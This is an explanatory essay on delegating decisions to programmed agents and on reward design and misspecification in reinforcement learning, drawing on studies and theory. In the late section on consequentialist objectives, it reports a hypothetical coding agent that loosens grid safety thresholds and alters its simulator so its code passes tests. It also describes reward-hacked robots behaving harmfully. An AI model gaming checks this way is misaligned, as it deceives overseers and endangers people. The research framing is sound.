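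Falling just short of the target costs far more than slightly overshooting it. If a group pays 8 coins too many, each of its four players loses 2 coins, but if it pays one coin too few, each has an even chance of losing everything. Players who cannot control the variation should therefore aim well above 80, as the groups with an average of 92 in effect did. Players who corrected their aim so exactly wasted fewer coins but left themselves almost no margin for error.

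People who played in person needed less margin because they could watch the pot. Many paid more than their share in the early rounds and then cut back. Delegates rarely did this and were much more likely than people to pay a lot throughout. VUB's *How Artificial Delegates Can Help Us Act More Socially* (2025), a press release from one of the universities involved, quotes the study's leader, Tom Lenaerts, as saying the delegates "struggle to respond effectively to unexpected circumstances or last-minute decisions".

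Part of the trouble was the form players had to complete. With five possible payments, it had twelve entries, but none referred to the round number, so a player who wanted to "pay 4 if we are behind with two rounds to go" had no way to program that. A language model that received the target and the number of rounds left might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

A mistake in a program also recurs whenever the same case comes up, while a person's slip affects one round. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) explored this difference with a mathematical model in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*.

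Terrucha and colleagues looked at how players behaved in a second game to decide whether groups had missed the target by mistake or on purpose. Players whose delegates had been in a failed group raised their payments, and those whose delegates had been in a successful group lowered them. The human groups that had failed mostly gave up, and their pots shrank. The researchers conclude that groups with delegates failed by mistake. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Groups that fell short partly through bad luck would tend to pay more next time even if nobody tried to correct anything, and only seven human groups failed.

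Players with delegates could also read one another's programs between the games. They might find that someone whose delegate had paid little had programmed it to respond fairly to what the others did. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that seeing this may make players more forgiving, but have not yet tested the idea.

### Delegates among people

A delegate that does well among other delegates may not do well among people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues took customised delegates from groups that had already succeeded and put them, with their programs unchanged, into groups with human players. They expected the delegates to encourage the people to pay more, but the mixed groups reached the target about as often as groups of people alone.

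The players' mistaken belief that delegates pay less than people was strongest in the five mixed groups that failed. In those groups, 80% of the people thought humans had paid more, but the delegates had paid very slightly more. The players did not know which members of the group were delegates, so they cannot have based this belief on what any particular delegate did.

Outside a laboratory, people often know that they are dealing with a machine, and they tend to cooperate with it less than with a person. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that their 1,198 participants treated a machine partner considerably better when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. Someone who programs a generous delegate might therefore get more cooperation, without changing its strategy, by making clear that it represents a person.

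People's willingness to cooperate with a delegate also depends on how it plays. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played games with language-model agents that could send messages. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as they did with other people, but this was not true of the selfish or cooperative agents. The fair agents achieved this despite breaking some of the promises they had made before the game. The result is evidence against assuming that a more generous program will always make others more generous.

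### Agents written by non-experts

Testing a new market or parking scheme with human volunteers is slow and expensive. Some researchers instead have people who are not experts in the subject each write a program, called a peer-designed agent, and then run these agents as often as they like. The method assumes that people can write agents that make decisions the way they would themselves.

Chalamish, Sarne and Lin (2012), in *The effectiveness of peer-designed agents in agent-based simulations*, defend the method. They used four games to measure how well people could reproduce their own strategies, then ran a large simulation with 34 agents, each written by a different person. The agents' strategies varied much more than those in earlier simulations, in which a few researchers had typically written all the agents.

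Variety among agents is useful, but each agent may still be a poor copy of its author. Elmalech and Sarne (2012), in *Evaluating the applicability of peer-designed agents in mechanisms evaluation*, compared 31 agents with 150 people searching for a good price in an online shop. The two groups behaved alike on average under some pricing arrangements and differed substantially under others. Even where the averages matched, individual strategies varied greatly. This may not matter to an experimenter predicting total sales, because individual differences can cancel out, but someone who relies on a single delegate has no other agents to offset its mistakes.

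Programming a delegate also does not seem to shift behaviour consistently in one direction. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people wrote agents that were more selfish than people usually are when bargaining in person. In the collective-risk game, however, delegates were more generous than people playing for themselves. A designer therefore cannot correct for the difference with a simple rule such as "make the agent a bit kinder".

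These comparisons all assume that developers' own strategies stay the same while they build the agent. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014), in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, tested this assumption with a computer game that has three doors. Each click on the current door pays a random sum, and switching to another door uses up a click without paying anything. A door that the player ignores shrinks and eventually disappears, but one click restores it to full size. Players get 50 unpaid clicks to explore the doors and then 50 paid ones.

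All three doors gave 6 points on average, so every switch in the second half was a waste. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, who introduced the game in 2004, had found that people keep switching anyway because they don't like to let a door disappear.

Elmalech and colleagues let 79 computer science students practice until each felt they had a strategy. They then randomly assigned 31 to play immediately and 48 to write an agent before playing themselves. In the first group, 32% played the paid half without switching, compared with 65% of those who had written an agent. The students who had written an agent also scored higher, closing 64% of the gap between the first group's average and the maximum score.

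The agents scored about as well as the people who wrote them did afterwards, so those people must have changed their strategies while writing. They could not run the agents to see how they did, so ordinary trial and error can't explain the change. An experimenter would conclude that the agents misrepresented people if they were compared with the students who had only played, but would find them faithful if they were compared with their own writers after the programming.

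A difference between how a person acts and how their delegate acts is therefore not always an error. The person may have noticed a fault in their strategy while coding it and given the delegate a better version. This probably happened in the doors game, where the difference was an improvement.

### Cooperation through programmed vehicles

The best-known evidence that people behave differently when they act through machines comes from a 2019 paper by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch. They ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans played a four-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by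 being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Players chose whether to use a car's air conditioning, which made the journey more comfortable but harmed the environment.

The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* reports that people cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance than when they made the same decisions directly. The researchers had expected the opposite because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that machine representatives might make people more selfish.

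Later experiments examined why the effect occurs and how far it extends. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming made short-term selfish rewards matter less in people's decisions. The effect persisted when people could reprogram their vehicles during the game, although they adjusted their programs in response to how others behaved. It also appeared in an abstract game without cars. A later study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, again found more cooperation when people programmed vehicles in advance.

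Every additional act of cooperation helps the group in the prisoner's dilemma because there is no target, whereas extra payments in one round of the collective-risk game are no use if the pot still ends up short. De Melo and his colleagues therefore give good reason to think that people become more willing to cooperate when they program a delegate, but not that their delegates will succeed at tasks that require coordination. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, delegates were at least as generous as people but still failed more often.

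### Whether the machine matters

Among several possible explanations for this greater willingness, Fernández Domingos and colleagues emphasise commitment. A player who has programmed a delegate cannot abandon a good plan halfway through, or stop paying in anger when someone else pays nothing. This probably helps in their game, where nobody could change a delegate. But it cannot fully explain de Melo's results, since his participants still cooperated more when they were free to reprogram their delegates.

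Another possibility is that the machine has little to do with it. Programming requires people to decide before anything has happened, when they are calm and have time to think. Gratch himself credits thinking about choices in advance. The most direct evidence comes from earlier experiments on fairness by de Melo and his colleagues, in which some participants programmed an agent and others only stated before the game what they would do in each situation. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that the results were the same. If so, stating a plan in advance may have the same effect as programming an agent.

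The doors experiment seems at first to contradict this. To test whether describing a strategy was enough, Elmalech and colleagues recruited another 100 people online and had half of them describe theirs in free text before playing. That half did no better than the other on any measure. Only writing an agent had an effect. Elmalech and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the people who described a strategy were mostly not programmers and may have differed from the students in other ways.

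The two findings may be compatible if what matters is having to decide what to do in specific cases. A player can write "I stick with the best door but keep an eye on the others" without noticing that keeping an eye on the others loses points. A program needs an exact condition for switching, and someone writing one may realise that there is no good reason to switch. A list of every possible situation also requires an exact answer for each. None of these experiments compares free text, a list of cases and a program in the same game with the same kind of people, which would be the obvious test.

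If reflection explains the effect, people could get some of the benefit without handing over control. The students in the doors game wrote an agent, put it aside and played better by hand. In the collective-risk game, players who planned this way could still top up the pot in the last two rounds.

But reflection does not always make people more cooperative, because some will use the time to find a better way to take advantage of others. The negotiating agents that were more selfish than people are one reason for caution. Another is that, in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, more people cheated when they delegated, even when they had to write an explicit rule for every face of the die. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or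 less cooperative and honest.

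## Writing a reward for a learning system

The delegates in the collective-risk game did only what someone had entered on a form. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead scores what happens at each step, and the system learns from those scores what to do. The designer doesn't have to foresee the right response to every history of a game, but does have to foresee what the system will do to collect as many points as possible.

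### How a lower score can win

Training aims to increase the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. If a system earns the same reward r at every step forever and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return is r / (1 − γ).

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel, which ends the task, and 0.3 points for each step on which it carries the parcel safely. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying the parcel for ever is worth 0.3 / 0.01, or 30 points, so the best policy is never to deliver it. The designer scored delivery far above a step of carrying, but training compares whole sequences of steps, and many small rewards can add up to more than one large one. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying the parcel for ever is worth only 3 points, so the best policy is to deliver it. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer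 specifies, even if it looks like a technical setting.

### A creature that needs food and water

Booth and colleagues studied whether people with training in the field avoid this trap. They used a simulated creature that lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. To spend as few steps hungry as possible, it should eat until it gets thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

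Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

| State of the creature | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being free of both hunger and thirst was best and should get the maximum reward, and that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The numbers all fit that ranking.

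A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry, and it is thirsty on about one step in ten. Its average reward per step is:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.17

The alternative is a round trip. The creature eats for ten steps, which is about how long thirst takes to arrive. It then walks d steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and d steps back, hungry only:

average = (10 × 1 − d × 1 + d × 0.3) / (10 + 2d)

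If the food is 3 steps from the water, the trip earns about 0.49 per step, much more than staying at the water. If the food is 9 steps away, the trip earns about 0.13 per step, less than the creature would earn by staying at the water and going hungry. Booth and colleagues describe the best policy under this reward as drinking indefinitely, which is consistent with these averages when the food is far away.

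This rough calculation ignores discounting, the 200-step limit, the step spent drinking and the moment when thirst arrives during a meal. It also assumes the creature never gets thirsty on the way to the food, although its chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is only 39% (0.9⁹). Accounting for everything except discounting and the step limit lowers the averages to about 0.32 and −0.08, so the trip is still worthwhile only when the food is close.

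Using the researchers' own measure of success as the reward avoids the problem. The reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, so a creature that stays at the water earns nothing.

Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the creature to "accumulate positive rewards at the water", but then submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry. The rough calculation would not have caught this mistake, because it gives 0.445 per step for staying at the water and 0.50 for the trip. Including thirst on the way to the food lowers the figure for the trip to about 0.39.

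### What thirty practitioners submitted

The 30 participants were 17 doctoral students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. Booth and colleagues called a reward valid for a layout if the best policy under it did as well as the best policy under the true measure of success.

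When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when the two were in opposite corners. The first 12 participants worked on a larger grid, where the longest walk was 16 steps. Four of them submitted a reward that was valid there, as did ten of the 18 who had the smaller grid.

Booth and colleagues concluded from the recordings that the main cause was how participants thought about rewards. Most (83%) set the numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. The students who misread the department-store graph neglected totals in much the same way. The percentages overlap because some participants did both. They also count only what people said, so a few participants may have thought about accumulation without mentioning it.

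The study used one task on two small grids, of 36 and 16 squares, and nearly all participants were students working under time pressure. The program moved the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new creature, so some may never have seen the hardest layout. Professionals with several weeks would probably do better, but they would face harder problems, since most real rewards have more than four numbers and no known measure of success to check them against. Booth and colleagues take the result as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

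Practitioners mostly work by trial and error outside the laboratory too. They train a system, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer who keeps adjusting a reward by trial and error until training goes well may end up with one that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting.

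They first looked for it without human participants. They generated 5,196 rewards for the hungry creature, trained creatures under each one with different settings, and ranked the rewards by how well the creatures did during training. If the same rewards worked well under all the settings, the rankings would agree. The correlation between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they changed how fast the algorithm learned, the correlation was 0.11.

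These correlations may exaggerate the problem. The researchers had removed only the obviously wrong rewards, so the rest presumably included many that still described the wrong task, and the ranking of bad rewards is largely luck. But some individual cases are hard to dismiss. Under one participant's reward, creatures trained with one standard algorithm were free of hunger for about 232,000 of a million training steps, while those trained with another were free of hunger for 107.

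Participants also overfitted. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid with the food close by. Fifteen of them had abandoned a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that gave about 1,000. The test is easy to fail, because a participant fails if any abandoned reward does much better with any of the three algorithms. It also didn't use the algorithm settings that the participant had chosen, and the submitted reward may have worked well with those.

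A company that replaces its training algorithm should recheck its rewards, even if nobody has changed them. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the learning reward freely and judge the results by the task reward.

### Hints and what they cost

Nearly all participants (97%) added hints to their rewards, such as points for not being thirsty, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of success. This practice, called reward shaping, is understandable on harder tasks, because a robot that earns points only for finishing a job may never finish it by chance and so have nothing to learn from.

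There is a safe way to give hints, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which might be higher for squares nearer the food. On each step, the system receives an extra reward of:

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over an endless run these extra rewards cancel out, leaving only −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the system does. They can therefore speed up learning without making a bad policy score higher than a good one. A plain bonus for each step spent near the food could make a bad policy score higher, because the creature could collect it forever without eating.

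*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* covers 19 publications on self-driving systems, 13 of which clearly used reward shaping. Some rewarded a car for keeping to the middle of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. The penalty usually encourages steady driving, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

The researchers propose eight checks for finding common faults in a reward. Most of the rewards they examined failed the first three, which look for unsafe hints, for drives that the reward ranks differently from people, and for too much tolerance of risk. Figures from a toy example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* show how the risk check works. A safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. If p is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

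10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 0

This gives p = 1/6, so a car trained on this reward would set off whenever its chance of crashing was below one in six. The 50-point penalty is therefore light, though without this calculation the designer may have thought it was heavy.

### Rewards written by language models

By 2026 language models could do much of this trial and error, and the rewards they write often train better policies than rewards written by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing ways to organise this process. In a typical run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads a description of a task and writes eight rewards as code. A program trains a policy under each reward and reports how well the policy performed, and the model uses the report to write eight more. After five rounds and 40 trained policies, the search returns a reward.

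Each simulated task also comes with a human-written reference reward. The model never sees this reward, but many methods use it to decide which candidates to keep. Other methods have a model judge still images of the robot instead. The researchers compared six published methods on 21 robot-control tasks and tested 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. They also built two methods of their own by combining a few simple choices, and these came first and second overall.

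To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected.

Some of the tasks required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but they made the robots flail wildly, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned similar scores, so the reference reward, which human experts had written, was at least partly at fault.

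In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, and both knew what it was about. On the clips they both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The main findings still depend little on such judgements, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid robots were the lowest possible, and the simulator measured the force on the arm. Across all the tasks, the raters thought the robot had largely done its job in 75 clips, and only 11 of those looked clearly unnatural.

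A model that judged the robots was an imperfect substitute for human raters because it was least reliable on high-scoring policies, where accurate ratings mattered most to the search. On those policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as on other policies. Some of that difference may reflect flaws in the benchmark rather than the model, since the benchmark gives high scores to robots that hop backwards. The researchers did not try other models as writers or judges, and they tested only robot control.

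### Scoring a reward before training

Training a policy is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a score that a designer can calculate first. A person ranks some recorded behaviours from best to worst, the reward ranks the same behaviours by their returns, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree. If neither ranking has ties, it is:

score = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

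P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

In the toy driving example, suppose the fourth option is a drive with a 10% chance of a crash. It earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

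*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports a test of the score with 11 practitioners, who used the same hungry creature as Booth's participants. They saw a ranking of 12 recorded runs, supposedly from an expert, and had to pick the better of two rewards. Each person made four choices without the score, four with it, and four with both the score and a chart. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with both. They also found the task less demanding when they had the score.

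The participants had an easier job than most designers. The experimenters had produced the ranking from the true measure of success, so it contained no human errors, and the evaluation of the method left out the time needed to make such a ranking. The participants also only had to choose between two finished rewards, which is simpler than writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners had to choose eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft meant to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips labelled with an expert's preferences, and could change the weights as often as they liked. After each change, everyone saw the return their reward gave each clip, and six people also saw the score. The researchers then trained spacecraft on the final rewards and counted how many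 touched down on the landing pad.

| Saw the score | Final score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.24 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |

On average, spacecraft landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the score and 20% when the designer had not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the group that had not seen the score had only five people, so one more success there would have raised its average by 20 percentage points and nearly halved the gap.

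The individual results suggest that a low score can expose mistakes in a reward. The three lowest scores, all below 0.5, belong to rewards that never produced a landing on the pad, and each has a weight that appears to have the wrong sign. One gave the spacecraft 20 points for crashing, and the other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad. However, one of the three participants had the score and submitted the reward anyway.

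A reward's score does not reliably predict how well a spacecraft trained on it will land. Spacecraft trained on a reward that scored 0.61 never landed on the pad, while those trained on one that scored 0.62 always did. One likely reason is that the score covers only the recorded clips, and training can find behaviour that appears in none of them. A reward can also rank the clips well and still be hard to learn from. The one that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing, on or off the pad, and nothing for anything else, so a spacecraft that kept crashing would get no sign that it was improving.

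Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer choose the weights that best fitted the expert's 148 preferences. Spacecraft trained with these weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as those whose designers had seen the score. Spacecraft trained with the simulator's built-in reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

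### Asking people to compare outcomes

Comparisons can also replace the written reward from the start. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried both approaches on three simulated problems: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to people with diabetes, and driving on a motorway. They first had a language model, Gemini 3, write rewards directly. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, it often wrote one that matched the intended reward no better than a reward written without any description.

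Their alternative has a language model suggest a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then generates pairs of outcomes and asks which is better. For example, it might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. Each pair differs in at most two features, and the program picks the pair on which its remaining candidate rewards disagree most. The resulting rewards matched the target much more closely than those Gemini 3 wrote directly.

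Comparisons had a larger advantage here than in Ellis and Huang's work with lotteries, where a good written description did nearly as well as a person's choices. Lockdown policy may be harder to put into words because it requires exact trade-offs between unlike things. But the answers to these comparisons came from either the target reward itself or a language model that had read a statement of the objectives, not from a person. Both sources are probably more consistent than a tired official would be.

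Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also use comparisons, but begin by asking the designer why each objective matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid tolls probably wants a cheap journey, and someone who wants it to avoid traffic wants a quick one. The designer then chooses a measure for each underlying aim, such as dollars spent or trip length, and answers questions about made-up journeys to set the weights. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights. If each ruled out half, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of the original set.

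Shi and Knox have worked out the theory but have not tested it with people. The method is fast only because it treats every answer as final, so one careless reply could permanently rule out the right weights. People do give careless replies, as the experiments with repeated lottery questions showed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts from a designer's existing reward and uses preferences to correct it. This should take fewer preference comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

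All of these methods can weigh only what the reward can measure. Suppose the designer of the scratching robot compares dozens of outcomes that differ in how long the itch lasts and how much energy the robot uses. If force on the patient's arm is not among the features, none of these comparisons will limit that force.

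## How optimisation and training widen the gap

A missing term in a reward may do no harm while a system is weak. If the reward for a robot that scratches a patient's arm ignores the force on the arm, nobody gets hurt as long as the robot can barely reach the patient. The omission becomes dangerous once training has made the robot capable enough to find unusual ways to raise its score.

### How a good proxy turns bad

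Suppose a cleaning robot works ten hours a day, spending *a* hours on the floors and *b* hours on the kitchen. Each extra hour in one place helps less than the hour before, so the value to the owner can be modelled as √*a* + √*b*. The robot's sensor measures only the floors, so the designer rewards it for *a* alone.

| Hours on floors (the proxy) | Hours on kitchen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
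| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to five hours, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who checked the results would think the reward was good. After that, the true value falls. It is back to 4 at nine hours, and the tenth hour lowers it by another 0.84, nearly twice the loss over the previous four hours combined. A robot that never got beyond six hours would serve the owner better than a perfect optimiser.

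The loss depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, the owner would get 10 from any split, so leaving out the kitchen would cause no loss.

### When the harm has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint C also rises with every attribute. A robot receives a proxy that rises with some attributes but ignores at least one, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

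If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score. In the cleaning example, the kitchen ends up getting no hours of cleaning. This is bad for the owner but not a disaster, because hours cannot go below zero.

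The main theorem is about disasters. For each level of utility u, it considers all the possible states that are at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u. Then optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while repeatedly returning to states at least as good as u.

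Roughly, the set is bounded if going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. If the true value were a + b and neither a nor b had a lower limit, a state with a at 1,000,010 and b at −1,000,000 would still be worth 10, so the set would be unbounded and the theorem would not apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a site that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward only two of these. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, whichever two they choose.

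The theorem relies on scarcity, on at least one missing attribute having a very low floor, and on a robot that never stops pursuing the same proxy. The last condition is the least realistic, since a company can change a recommender that is driving its users away. The theorem also does not show how soon the harm begins.

Relaxing that condition allows a remedy. When the cleaning robot spends one hour on the floors, a little more time there is worth about three times as much as the same time in the kitchen, so rewarding floors is sensible. At five hours, extra time is worth the same in either place, and the owner should stop the robot or change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps rewarding whatever currently matters most can keep gaining, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the robot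 may waste resources, it could wreck something the reward omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to make the robot hold every unrewarded attribute constant, so that it can increase its reward only through real improvements. But this requires protecting even the attributes that nobody thought to list.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something besides the real goal, as it did for the delivery robot that never hands over its parcel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can cause this fault if the agent must wait a very long time after reaching the goal before it can try again.

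### How much a designer would have to specify

Designers who cannot keep revising a reward might try to make it good enough from the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information that would take for consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The paper assumes that the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

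One way to define a catastrophe is to compare two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward knows a great deal about the world but not what its designer wants, and would probably rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A catastrophe is any outcome whose value falls below a threshold V, set between the values of these two outcomes.

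To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer really wants:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, q)

Here q is roughly the average true value of optimising a random reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

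D(V, q) = V · log₂(V / q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V) / (1 − q))

The designer has to identify a safe outcome, which takes more information when safe outcomes are rarer. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer also needs about 1/p alternatives, where p is the probability that a given outcome is possible.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions, which would make a safe objective impractical. But the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about the size of a novel's text. For D alone to reach terabytes, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. This is conceivable if an outcome is a record of everything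 the agent will ever observe, because almost all possible records are noise.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the bound could remain just as large. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. If instead a group had 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being achievable, the chance that at least one was achievable would be 63%. The factor 1/p would then fall from 1,000 to about 1.6.

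The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is achievable. This is doubtful too, because what people have found possible partly shapes what they want.

The result is therefore more useful for understanding how a catastrophe could arise than for estimating its likelihood. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

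Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalised for moving away from harmless, uninformed behaviour. However tight the limit on the information in the proxy, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives a better result than that uninformed behaviour, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. The cleaning robot that stops at five hours is an example. The theorem proves that a suitable penalty exists, but does not provide a way to find it.

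Most deployed systems stop learning before release, so they do not explicitly maximise anything while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to be cautious without first knowing what a reward leaves out. It starts from the idea that a written reward shows what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, but is much weaker evidence of what they would want in others.

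Their example is a robot that travels to a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. Its designer tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that there might be lava. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w* the weights that would express what the designer really wants. The robot works out how it would behave on the training maps under w̃, and records the average features of that behaviour as φ̃. It then assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on those maps:

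P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

A higher β means more confidence in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability the robot assigns to w* before seeing the designer's reward, and Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written.

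The training maps have no lava, so φ̃ has a zero for lava and the weight on lava doesn't affect the result. The robot learns a lot about grass but is still as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

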